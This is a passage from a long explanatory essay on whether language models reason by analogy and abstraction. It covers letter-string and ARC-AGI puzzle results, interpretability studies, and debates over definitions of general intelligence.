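Four of the five models beat the earlier human score of 51.5 percent on the harder set, and GPT-5.4 scored almost twice as high. Long and colleagues don't describe giving the models a programming tool, so GPT-5.4 apparently kept track of positions through written reasoning alone. It still solved 89.33 percent of the one-step puzzles at low reasoning effort. But more time didn't always help, since GLM-5.3 was the slowest model, at about 64 seconds per puzzle, and the least accurate.

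The human score is a weak standard because it comes from 97 people whom Webb and colleagues recruited online and paid three dollars each for up to ten minutes' work. Long and colleagues did not test people themselves and use the score only for context. They ran GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting and the other models at their makers' default settings, so the models' ranking may partly reflect these settings.

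They also used a single scrambled alphabet, and the puzzles had been public since the earlier dispute. Some models may have learned from them, although the public puzzles didn't help GLM-5.3 much. A new alphabet would be an easy way to check for this, and Webb and colleagues had included one.

The puzzles were also the simplest kind, with no doubled letters, reversed strings or other distractions added to the scrambled alphabet. Most people had failed puzzles that included these, as had GPT-4. The results refute the claim that language models can't apply a familiar idea in an unfamiliar alphabet, but the puzzles didn't test whether GPT-5.4 can find the kind of reversal that Copycat occasionally found in xyz.

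### Beyond letters

Language models can carry an idea from one field to another, which Forbus and colleagues had criticized Copycat for being unable to do. *LLMs as Models for Analogical Reasoning* (2024) asked people and models to transfer the relations in meaning among a set of words to strings of symbols. In the standard version, GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama-405B scored somewhat lower than people, but the difference was not statistically significant.

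Models have also improved at matching stories. McGovern, Craig and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Know More Than They Say*, gave models a short narrative and 20 others, and asked them to score how closely each of the others paralleled the first. The correct matches illustrated the same proverb as the first narrative. In one matching pair, a business owner recalls hard times and says that the most precious gold goes through the hottest furnace in one story, and a village presenter's setbacks make her stronger in the other. On a scale where 1 means that every true match ranks above every false one, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 both scored about 0.82. Two small Llama models scored about 0.35, and in comparisons of one true match with one false one, they ranked the true match higher only about half the time.

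The set included false matches that resembled the original on the surface, so the large models can't have succeeded just by matching shared words. McGovern and colleagues shuffled the candidates but did not report whether position affected the models' scores, as it had affected GPT-4's. They also did not report how well people do on the same ranking task.

### Inside the models

Hofstadter cared about how a model finds its answers, and good answers alone don't show that. To find out, researchers have begun to look inside open models, whose weights anyone can download.

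Lee, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Analogies*, tested models on items such as "Persuasion is to Jane Austen as 1984 is to", where the answer is George Orwell. They kept only the items where the model correctly named both authors when asked directly. They also removed any it could answer without Jane Austen's name, since it might just associate 1984 with Orwell. If a model failed on the remaining items, it had the facts but didn't make the analogy.

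When the models succeeded, the researchers could usually read the relation "author of" from the activity in their middle and upper layers, but when the models failed, it was often missing. Replacing the first pair with one from an item the model had solved corrected up to 38.4 percent of the failures. For those that remained, the researchers copied the activity at the second name, such as "Jane Austen", to the word "as", which corrected up to another 38.1 percent. In these cases, the network already contained the relation, but it hadn't reached the word "as". People mostly have trouble finding a relation and can apply it fairly easily afterwards, whereas the models had trouble with both steps.

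Lee and colleagues also compared the model's internal activity for pairs of analogous stories. In one pair, the activity for "water" in one story most resembled the activity for "air" in the other, and "house" was paired with "lungs". This matching was stronger when the model chose the right story. It resembles the mapping in Gentner's theory, though the correlation doesn't prove that the matching produced the right answers.

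Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found a more specific mechanism in Llama3-70B's attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from one place in a text to another. For example, the list "dog cup dog, pen hat pen, sun key" should continue with "sun". Heads in the early layers represent each word by its role, so both "dog cup dog" and "pen hat pen" become something like A B A. Heads in the middle layers use this pattern to predict another A. Later heads retrieve the word that A stands for this time, "sun".

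Models learn these steps during training rather than being programmed with them. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained small networks from scratch to see when such mechanisms appear. Networks that saw few symbols and few rules first solved the task with simple statistics, and developed the symbolic method only with further training. Whether the symbolic method appeared did not depend on the network's design. Two networks can therefore solve the same puzzles by different methods.

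Hofstadter might not be impressed by a mechanism that works on roles alone, because, like SME, it should work just as well with nonsense words. But language models contain more than roles. Lee and colleagues found that the activity carrying the relation "author of" also carried facts about the particular author or book. SME had nothing like that. Both studies used open models much weaker than GPT-5.4, so the best current models may work differently.

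### More than one good answer

Nearly all the letter-string scores above count only one answer as correct, but Hofstadter and Mitchell designed the puzzles to have several reasonable answers, some deeper than others. *Can Large Language Models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) acknowledges the problem even for very short strings. If ab changes to ac, then gh should probably change to gi, but someone who replaces the last letter with c and answers gc has also followed a rule.

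Lewis and Mitchell checked how many of a sample of wrong answers followed a different rule that also fitted the example. The share was 39 percent for people, 22 percent for GPT-4 and 6 percent for GPT-3. GPT-4's alternatives were all literal, like gc. People also found more inventive ones. When a letter was out of place, for instance, some people worked out how far it had moved in the example and moved the corresponding letter by the same amount. When Webb and colleagues let GPT-4 use programs, 46 percent of its errors followed a valid alternative rule.

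The 2026 scores also treat valid alternative answers as errors, because Long and colleagues counted only exact matches with the expected answer. Several models had particular trouble with puzzles such as "abcwe changes to abcde, so what should ijkxm change to?" The expected answer is ijklm, which puts the alphabet back in order, but a solver could also replace the fourth letter with d and write ijkdm. On the two-step version, Kimi-K3 gave the expected answer 48 percent of the time, GLM-5.3 7 percent and Qwen3.8-27B 3 percent. In the earlier study, GPT-4 with programs missed all 20 puzzles of this type, but 16 of its answers followed a valid alternative rule. The 2026 figures don't show how many of the newer models' errors followed such a rule. Mitchell would probably find ijkdm as unconvincing as ijd, but a model that prefers a shallow rule has a different weakness from one that finds no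 rule.

One way around the problem is to have people rate the answers. Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, did this for word analogies such as "enigma is to puzzlement as explosion is to ___". They compared answers from six models with answers people had given in an earlier study. About 390 people then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the second pair of words preserved the relation in the first.

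Five of the six models received higher average ratings than people, but by at most 0.18 points. The models gave some answers that no person had given. For the explosion, raters gave the models' answer "shock" 6.38 and the best human answer, "chaos", 5.62. The models' advantage disappeared when Liu and colleagues compared only the most common answers, because many rare, weak answers had lowered people's average.

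People's answers were also more varied. The most common answer to each item made up 64 percent of people's answers, compared with 85 percent of the models' answers. The researchers set some models to exclude unlikely words, which explains part of the difference. The extra variety mostly lowered people's ratings, but it also reflected real differences in how they read a relation. For example, there are two good ways to complete "diary is to person as biography is to ...". People tended to say "author", because a person writes a diary, while models tended to say "subject", because a diary is about a person.

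The study's title refers to an old theory that treats words as points in space. The step from "man" to "woman", applied to "king", should lead to "queen", so that the four words form a parallelogram. People gave higher ratings to answers that fitted this pattern in a standard map of word meanings. The models' internal representations predicted the ratings much less well. Models can therefore give answers that fit the theory without necessarily finding them the way it describes.

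### Noticing without a hint

In all these experiments, the researchers presented both of the things to be compared. But in Mitchell's example of the delayed flight, your friend's story reminds you of your trip to Adelaide without anyone telling you to think of it.

Psychologists have studied how people make analogies since 1980, when Gick and Holyoak asked participants how a doctor could destroy a tumour with rays that would also harm the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. Participants had first read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along different roads. *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) recounts that in one experiment only 35 to 43 percent solved the problem without a hint, while in another everyone did once the researchers told them to use the story.

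GPT-3 behaved similarly. When Webb and colleagues gave it the general's story followed by the tumour problem, it found the solution. When they added two irrelevant stories, it suggested injecting the radiation instead, until they told it to consider the stories. But these were single conversations, and the puzzle is so well known that its solution probably appears many times in current models' training data.

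*Can LLMs Help Improve Analogical Reasoning For Strategic Decisions?* (2025) tested whether people and GPT-4 would use an earlier story without a hint. When the tumour story was the right one to use, GPT-4 reported using it in none of 15 cases, and people in 3 of 48. The study concludes that people did better, but this is very weak evidence. If GPT-4 noticed the analogy as often as people did, it would still miss it in all 15 cases about 38 percent of the time. People were also about as likely to report using the story when it was the wrong one (4 of 59 cases).

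Better evidence comes from models that had to propose research ideas. In *Unlocking LLM Creativity in Science through Analogical Reasoning*, Shen, Druckmann and Zou (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for solutions to 50 research problems. The models kept returning to the same few ideas. Only seven or eight different fields appeared among 150 proposals for a problem, and asking for solutions from other fields barely helped.

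The researchers then had the models list the things and relations in a problem, find another field with similar relations, and use that analogy to search for a solution. One model compared an implant that releases a cancer drug to an underground tank that leaks chemicals, and proposed adapting software that predicts how pollution spreads through groundwater. Another analogy compared brain signals to earthquakes, because sensors outside the head pick up waves from hidden sources, as seismometers on the ground do.

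A language model judged at least half of these solutions to be new, compared with fewer than one in ten when the models received no such instructions. Human judges also found them more novel than the ordinary cross-field proposals 78 percent of the time. When the researchers tested analogy-based solutions to four biomedical problems, the solutions did better than established methods on several measures. The models could evidently make distant and useful analogies, but they rarely did so until told to. The researchers didn't ask scientists to propose solutions under the same conditions, so the study can't show that people would have done better without prompting.

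Shen and colleagues also had a language model score how insightful each analogy was. Its judgements of novelty and quality agreed with people's about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement was weakest on depth. Depth is what Hofstadter and Mitchell cared about when they preferred wyz to xyd. To test how well a current model judges depth, researchers could ask it for several answers to a new letter-string puzzle, have it rank them, and compare its ranking with people's. They would have to avoid xyz, because a model could have learned from Mitchell's published explanations that wyz is the elegant answer.

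## Can current models solve abstract puzzles of an unfamiliar kind?

Letter-string puzzles all look alike, so a solver who has seen a few hundred has a good idea of what the next one will involve. Hofstadter also liked picture puzzles called Bongard problems, in which almost any feature can matter. To test models on unfamiliar puzzles, AI researchers now mostly use a series of tests called ARC-AGI, whose designers have twice released a harder version. By November 2026, the best models solved nearly all the puzzles in all three versions. Researchers still disagree about whether the models have developed fluid intelligence or have mainly had a lot of practice and computing power.

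### Bongard problems

A Bongard problem has two groups of simple pictures, one on the left and one on the right. The solver has to find something that is true of every picture on the left and of none on the right. *Bongard Problems* (Hodges, 2026) gives two examples. In one by Mikhail Bongard, who invented the puzzles, the shapes on the left have roughly triangular outlines and those on the right have roughly four-sided ones. In a harder one by Hofstadter, the curves are longer than the straight lines in each picture on the left and shorter in each picture on the right.

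Nobody who saw only one of Hofstadter's pictures would think to compare curves with straight lines. A solver could correctly describe the number, size and position of its shapes without finding the answer. The solver has to see that none of these descriptions separates the two groups, discard them, and look for a different property in the same pictures.

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, Hofstadter imagined a program that could solve such puzzles. It would first detect simple features such as line segments and curves, and label basic shapes such as circles. It would then look for relations, such as one shape being to the right of another, and for regularities among its own descriptions. "Sameness-detectors" would react when several pictures started to get the same description. A network of linked concepts would let the program replace an idea that nearly fitted with a related one, so that it could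 accept a rough triangle as a triangle. Much of this design reappeared in Copycat.

Hofstadter wrote that skill at these problems lies "very close to the core of 'pure' intelligence". Hodges points out that it is odd to dismiss AI as mere pattern matching when Hofstadter put recognizing patterns near the centre of intelligence. But Hofstadter demanded that the recognizer decide for itself what to look for.

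Bongard's problems are no longer a good test of whether a model can solve unfamiliar puzzles, because they and their solutions are on the web, where a model can learn them. Each answer is also a sentence, which someone has to grade. ARC-AGI avoids both difficulties by keeping some puzzles secret and asking for answers that a computer can check.

### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first ARC puzzles in 2019, along with a definition of intelligence. He argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce skill by building in knowledge or supplying enough practice. Deep Blue, for example, was extremely skilled at chess, but its programmers had built in that skill and it couldn't learn any other. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills, given what a system already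 knows and how much experience it gets. Suppose two people who have never played cards reach the same standard at a game, one after three hands and the other after three thousand. They are equally skilled, but the first is more intelligent by this definition.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, similarly defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as a system that could learn everything people can, as efficiently as they do.

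Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (Beger, Yi and colleagues, 2025) lists the knowledge that Chollet meant the puzzles to require, including the ideas of an object and of number, basic geometry, and a preference for simple rules. People have all of this from early childhood, so schooling should give a solver little advantage.

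A very small puzzle of this type, simplified from one that Beger and colleagues used, has single rows instead of full grids:

| Before | After |
|---|---|
| green, grey, orange | grey |
| yellow, yellow, magenta, red, red | magenta |
| grey, green, orange | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be "answer grey", but the second example rules that out. "Answer with the colour that appears once" fits the second but not the first, where each of the three colours appears once. "Answer with the middle colour" fits both, so the missing answer is green. Real puzzles have grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, and one wrong cell makes the whole answer wrong.

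### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The original set, now called ARC-AGI-1, has 1,000 puzzles. On average, people solved 64 percent of the puzzles in one public portion. The 2024 competition offered $600,000 for a program that scored above 85 percent on secret puzzles, and the best entry scored about 54 percent.

Some of the early progress came from brute force. In June 2024 Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, had a language model write and refine thousands of candidate programs for each puzzle. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, this solved 43 percent of a 100-puzzle set that the foundation keeps off the web, at $400 a puzzle. By December Jeremy Berman had a more selective method that improved programs by a kind of artificial evolution and solved 53.6 percent for about $29 a puzzle.

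That same month, a preview of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 76 percent using little computation and 88 percent using more. Chollet called it "a genuine breakthrough". ARC Prize's *Results* lists the same score, 98.5 percent, for ten models released since June 2026, so the few remaining puzzles may be ambiguous or faulty.

ARC Prize designed ARC-AGI-2, released in 2025, to keep the same format but resist brute force. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of that year's competition solved only 24 percent, though at 20 cents a puzzle. Better-funded commercial models soon did much better. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that in December 2025 a startup called Poetiq solved 75 percent of the public puzzles for under $8 each, using OpenAI's GPT-5.2 with its own prompts and code, and describes this as well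 beyond human level. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8 percent on ARC Prize's own test.

Cheap systems have nearly caught up with the big commercial models, which can't enter the competition because entries must run on limited hardware without internet access. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) summarizes the results from 4 December 2026, in which four teams scored above 85 percent on the secret puzzles and Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25 percent.

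Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes another leading entry. Several copies of an open language model each write a program that turns the "before" grids into the "after" grids, and test it on the examples. Another copy inspects their solutions and revises the proposed answers. The system scored 87.22 percent on the public leaderboard in twelve hours on four modest graphics processors. Frieder compressed the model heavily to fit it on these processors and trained it further on its own recorded attempts. Frieder attributes the score to many such choices rather than to any single idea.

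### Games without instructions

Both of these versions give the solver everything it needs at the start, and ARC Prize says in its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that they measured "passive fluid intelligence". ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to try the controls to learn what they do, guess what counts as winning, and then plan how to win. One game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, but nothing on the screen explains this.

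Before the launch, ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles. At least one person solved each game, which doesn't mean that a typical person could solve them all. ARC Prize also recorded how many moves people took, because the score depends on efficiency. At launch, the score for a level was the square of the ratio of the human standard to the model's number of moves, so a model that needed 100 moves where the human standard was 10 got 1 percent. A model could therefore complete a fair number of levels and still get a very low score.

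The first scores were below 1 percent. R&D World reported 0.50 percent for the early leader, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43 and 0.18 percent for two newer models. Four months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 percent.

Part of the rise came from a change in the harness, the software that shows the game to the model and passes back its moves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 tripled its score when the harness kept the model's earlier reasoning and condensed long histories. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

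Since September, ARC Prize has reported two scores for each model, one from each of two harnesses. In the standard harness, only the notes the model writes carry over from one move to the next. In the other, which uses an adapter from the model's maker, the model's hidden reasoning carries over too. The table combines ARC Prize's results with the standard-harness scores that Faisal reports.

| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3, standard | ARC-AGI-3, adapter |
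|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 (July) | 92.5% | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 (July) | 90.4% | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 (September) | 95.0% | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 91.3% | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 93.8% | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 (November) | 95.8% | 70.3% | 100% |

The title of Constantin (2026), *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, states the sceptical view. But the adapter contains no information about the games. It only lets the model remember its earlier thinking, which human players could already do. Under the standard harness, the model has to rely on notes, like a player with amnesia. That is a reasonable test of whether a model knows what to write down, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should pass it, but a model that fails may still understand the game.

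Astra also played efficiently. With the adapter and at maximum effort, it used fewer moves than the median successful human on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer per level on average. ARC Prize says it had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

Astra invented a shorthand in its notes for the state of each game. One entry was a plan to extend one coloured mechanism, retract another and then shorten the first. When researchers also let Astra write and run code, it wrote a small program to find its way through the maze, then added one for combat and one to predict the patrols, and checked its predictions against what happened.

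Astra's best run cost $18,817, while people received about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they completed. Other systems have come much closer to what people were paid. The *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists one that scored 99 percent on the 25 public games for $400, or $16 a game. It wrote a program to simulate each game and used the program to plan. However, its designer could study those games in advance, while Astra was tested on games that were not public.

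### Right answers by unintended rules

None of these scores shows what rule a model used. Mitchell's group has studied this with ConceptARC, a set of easier puzzles it published in 2023. Each puzzle involves one of 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" or "same and different". A system that has grasped a concept should be able to use it in all the puzzles built around it.

*Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), by the same group, found that a version of GPT-4 that saw the grids as images did much worse than one that read them as text. Beger and colleagues repeated the comparison with three reasoning models from 2025, using a digit for each colour in the text version. The table gives the share of 480 puzzles that each model answered correctly at medium effort.

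| Solver | Text | Pictures | Pictures, with programming tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% |
| People | – | 73.0% | – |

The models often couldn't tell how many rows and columns a picture had, and when they could write code, they used it to measure the image. A Bongard problem presented as a picture would therefore have tested their ability to read images before it tested their ability to abstract.

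Beger and colleagues also asked the models to state the rule they had found, and compared these rules with ones people had written. They sorted the rules into those that used the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that were wrong. In one puzzle, the solver has to remove the top and bottom objects, and one person wrote exactly that. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by colour code number, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the test.

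In the puzzle about the middle colour, Claude's rule gave the right answer. The rule was to take the colours that appeared least often, put their codes in numerical order and choose the second, or the only one if there was just one. The same rule works for both examples in the simplified version above, where green is 3, grey is 5, magenta is 6 and orange is 7. In the first row, each colour appears once, and grey has the second-lowest code. In the second row, only magenta appears once. But in the third row, the rule gives grey, while the middle colour is green.

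When the puzzles were given as text, the best models' rules captured the intended idea considerably less often than people's did, so the models' scores overstated their ability at abstraction. When the puzzles were given as pictures, the scores understated it, because many of the models' rules were the intended ones but the models couldn't apply them to the grid. A model's answer followed its stated rule in over 90 percent of the cases the researchers checked, so the stated rules are probably a fair guide to how the models solved the puzzles.

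The comparison with people is a little unfair because the models received digits, which have a natural order, while the people saw colours, which don't, so no person could have sorted the shapes by colour code. Beger and colleagues don't count such rules as mistakes. Still, the code numbers are an accident of how someone typed up the puzzle, like the letter d in the answer xyd. A solver with the sense of what is essential that Hofstadter describes would have preferred a rule based on "middle".

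In a larger study, *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) wrote a program that generates new puzzles and used it to make 100 for each of the 16 concepts. Each puzzle has three examples and ten test grids instead of the usual few, which gives more chances to detect a model using a shortcut. They tested only models with public weights. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, answered 63.5 percent of the test grids correctly, but even the most consistent model got all ten right on fewer than 24 percent of the puzzles.

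If Qwen's mistakes had been random, it would have solved all ten grids on only about 1 percent of puzzles. So apparently the models had a dependable rule for some puzzles, but for many others they either had a rule that worked on only some grids or made mistakes in applying the right rule. The researchers don't report how consistent people are across ten grids. The models did best on concepts that depend on position, such as "centre", where Qwen scored 83 percent. It scored 33 percent on counting and 36 percent on "same and different".

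The researchers also looked at the models' internal activity. Puzzles that called for the same operation, such as recolouring or moving an object, produced similar activity even when their rules had little else in common. Puzzles that shared an idea such as "inside and outside" were less likely to produce similar activity. The models had therefore formed abstractions that held across many different puzzles, but these mostly concerned what to do, and Hofstadter cared more about recognising what kind of situation a puzzle presents. The models may also have represented situations, since a model could represent "inside" in a way that has less effect on its overall activity.

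### Fluidity or practice?

On the optimistic reading, the rising scores show that models are developing fluid intelligence. The best evidence is Astra's performance on games it had not seen. Its weights didn't change while it played, so it must have worked out each game's rules from a modest number of moves. Higher spending doesn't explain its success, because its highest score in the standard harness came from its cheapest run, which used maximum reasoning effort and cost $26,098. With no reasoning, it scored 35.2 percent and cost almost twice as much.

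Sceptics attribute the scores to search, practice on similar puzzles and money. Money is the weakest of these explanations, because the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24 to 91 percent between the 2025 and 2026 competitions, although entries still had to run on limited hardware. This comparison leaves out what companies spent training the open models that entrants used.

Search explains more. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that looks for short programs that fit the examples. It solved 13.3 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles at a cost of $0.000035 each. But search can also be fluid. Copycat tries out possibilities too, many of them at random, and Hofstadter considered it fluid because what it found changed where it looked next. Greenblatt's method relied on trying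 a very large number of programs. Frieder's system for the games is closer to Copycat, since it keeps lists of the rules it has confirmed and ruled out, and uses a few moves at a time to test the next idea. However, a person designed that routine, so it is better evidence about the system as a whole than about the language model inside it.

Practice is the hardest explanation for a good score to rule out. The technical report *ARC Prize 2025* warns of new forms of contamination, in which training on public puzzles helps with secret ones. One sign was that models used the right colour for each digit without being told the code. Small networks trained only on ARC can also do surprisingly well. Vakde, in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, trained one from scratch in an hour and a half, and notes that the training puzzles contain every concept needed for the test puzzles. Faisal mentions a network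 with 76 million weights, tiny by current standards, that reached 35.69 percent on ARC-AGI-2. These networks can't do anything else, so a moderate ARC score, like Deep Blue's skill at chess, is not a sign of general intelligence.

But small networks like these, trained only on puzzles, have scored far lower than general models. When Mondorf and colleagues trained two specialised networks on their generated puzzles, the networks scored 17.6 and 7.4 percent, while Qwen scored 63.5 percent. Qwen is far larger, which may explain some of the gap, but it also has knowledge from outside the puzzles.

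The 2026 scores in the table give the sceptics better evidence. In July, GPT-5.6 solved 92.5 percent of ARC-AGI-2 but scored only 7.8 percent on ARC-AGI-3. People who had never seen either kind of puzzle could do both. If the first score had measured a general ability to learn new rules, more of it should have carried over to ARC-AGI-3's games. The harness and the severe scoring explain some of the drop, but even triple GPT-5.6's score is far below Astra's. The next models improved very quickly, after their makers had had months to study the format. Keeping the test games hidden stops a model from memorizing the answers, but a company can still build thousands of similar games and train on them.

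For this reason, nobody outside the companies can apply Chollet's definition to their models. The definition compares the skill a system gains with the experience it needed, and ARC-AGI-3 counts only the experience a model gets while playing. Astra needed fewer moves than people did, but if it had practised on a hundred thousand similar games, it was a less efficient learner than a person playing for the first time.

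The scores refute the claim that language models can't work out an unfamiliar rule from a few examples, but they don't show how unfamiliar a rule the models can handle. ARC Prize itself says that Astra's result is not proof of AGI, because the games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite goals.

Anyone with enough computing power could help settle the matter by training two copies of a model in the same way, except that one would never see grid puzzles or games like those in ARC-AGI-3. If that copy played nearly as well as the other, practice on similar puzzles could not explain the result. Researchers could test for shortcuts with less computing power by giving a model the same grids with the colour codes shuffled. A model that had found the middle colour would answer as before, while one that had sorted the codes would often change its answer.

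The most natural test is a model's score on the first day of a new kind of puzzle, before the model's developer can prepare. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 early in 2027, but Faisal reports that it will require models to come up with new ideas rather than use known ones, so a low score might only mean that invention is harder. A fairer test would be a new format that untrained people find about as easy as the present games, with a harness that lets models keep their reasoning from the start. If models that now score almost 100 percent on the present games did about as well as those people on the first day, that would be strong evidence of fluid intelligence. If they began near zero again and caught up within months, practice would be the better explanation for their high scores.

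## How wide is the gap between current AI and general intelligence?

Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show how well a model can do everything else people can learn to do. Assessments of that wider range differ greatly. In 2025, a group scored GPT-5 on ten mental abilities and put it a little over halfway to general intelligence. A few months later, four professors argued in *Nature* that language models already had general intelligence. By November 2026, the best model matched professionals on about two in five freelance projects, and that month Claude helped prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics.

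The definition of AGI also matters commercially. Under an October 2025 agreement, Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached AGI. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* reports that a panel of experts must then verify the claim.

### Ten abilities

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define artificial general intelligence as AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of "a well-educated adult". They reject economic definitions, since the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly considered one such definition, under which an AI would qualify if it could generate $100 billion in profit.

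Hendrycks and colleagues scored two OpenAI models on ten abilities, each weighted at 10 percent. They chose the abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which developed out of Cattell's division between fluid and crystallized intelligence. Psychologists built the theory from a century of studies of which test scores rise and fall together, and most major intelligence tests now follow it.

| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
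|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Storing long-term memories | 0% | 0% |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4% | 4% |
| Vision | 0% | 4% |
| Hearing and speech | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

On-the-spot reasoning is the closest of the ten abilities to Cattell's fluid intelligence. GPT-5 got full marks for deduction, planning and working out what other people believe, half marks for induction, and none for adaptation. Examiners can measure adaptation with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which people learn only whether each choice was right, and have to work out the sorting rule and notice when it changes. Adaptation is probably the closest item on the list to what Hofstadter meant by fluidity, but it counts for one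 percentage point, the same as moving a mouse pointer quickly.

The 57 percent total is also out of date. In August 2026, the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed scores only for GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of ARC-AGI-3's games from feedback alone, so it would probably earn the point for adaptation.

Both models scored zero for long-term memory storage. One test is whether a system can summarize the ending of a draft novel that a user showed it the day before. Hendrycks and colleagues think this may be the most significant obstacle to AGI, and they warn that a total score can hide it. An AI that scored 90 percent overall but zero for storage would still have a form of "amnesia", so they recommend publishing all ten scores as well as the total.

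The total also depends on how one combines the scores. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) uses the same scores but argues that averaging them hides the weakest abilities. The geometric mean of GPT-5's ten scores (the tenth root of their product) is zero, because at least one of the scores is zero. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a measure of generality that gives half its weight to sensing and movement, so a machine with perfect reasoning and no ability to sense or move would score 50 percent. Hendrycks and colleagues count seeing and hearing but not movement or touch, so they would deduct nothing for clumsiness.

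*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) compares several kinds of definition and credits this one with fixing its list of abilities in advance, so that a company can't pick the ones its model is good at. But the definition only requires a system to cover the ten areas, not to transfer what it knows to new conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues do advise examiners to reword questions, in case a company has trained its model on the originals. That guards against memorized answers, but Hofstadter wanted to know what a system does when the situation itself is new.

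### "The evidence is clear"

In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) answer yes. The four professors, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, start from a common definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do. They argue that a machine needn't be perfect or good at everything, since no person is. They say it needs more than superficial ability in many fields.

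Chen and colleagues argued in February 2026 that the best language models had reached the first two of three tiers of evidence for general intelligence, and that this was enough to establish it. Erika Johnson, writing for their university, describes the tiers. A system at the first tier can hold an adequate conversation. A system at the second wins gold medals at olympiads, solves doctoral-level problems in several fields, and is competent at creative and practical reasoning. The third tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which few people ever make.

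Chen and colleagues' best argument is that fairness requires judging AI by the standard we apply to people. We credit other people with general intelligence after talking to them and watching them solve problems, without looking inside their heads, and often on much weaker evidence than language models provide. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on a news site for philosophers, quotes this argument, and the discussion below it reproduces several of their answers to objections. When critics say that models need far more text than a child hears, Chen and colleagues reply that a chess master who took ten years to reach a given level plays as well as one who took a year. By Chollet's definition, though, the faster learner is more intelligent. When critics say that models only act on request, Chen and colleagues compare them to the Oracle of Delphi, which answered questions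 but set itself no goals.

Some philosophers who commented on the post thought these answers were too quick. Daniel Story noticed that the definition seems to change during the argument. When critics say that some human tasks require a body, Chen and colleagues call this a human-centred bias and mention Stephen Hawking, who communicated almost entirely through text and synthesized speech. But their own definition refers to the tasks that humans can do, so it was already human-centred. *Turing cycles* (2026), a philosophy blog post, makes a similar objection, that Chen and colleagues slip from discussing general intelligence to AGI.

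Tim Maudlin repeated Block's objection that a machine could give good answers by looking them up in a table. In Maudlin's view, we credit other people with intelligence because we have reason to believe they produce their answers much as we do. Knowing that engineers built a machine to produce such answers weakens that inference, just as a shopper who knows that convincing fake fruit is on sale should look more carefully at an apple.

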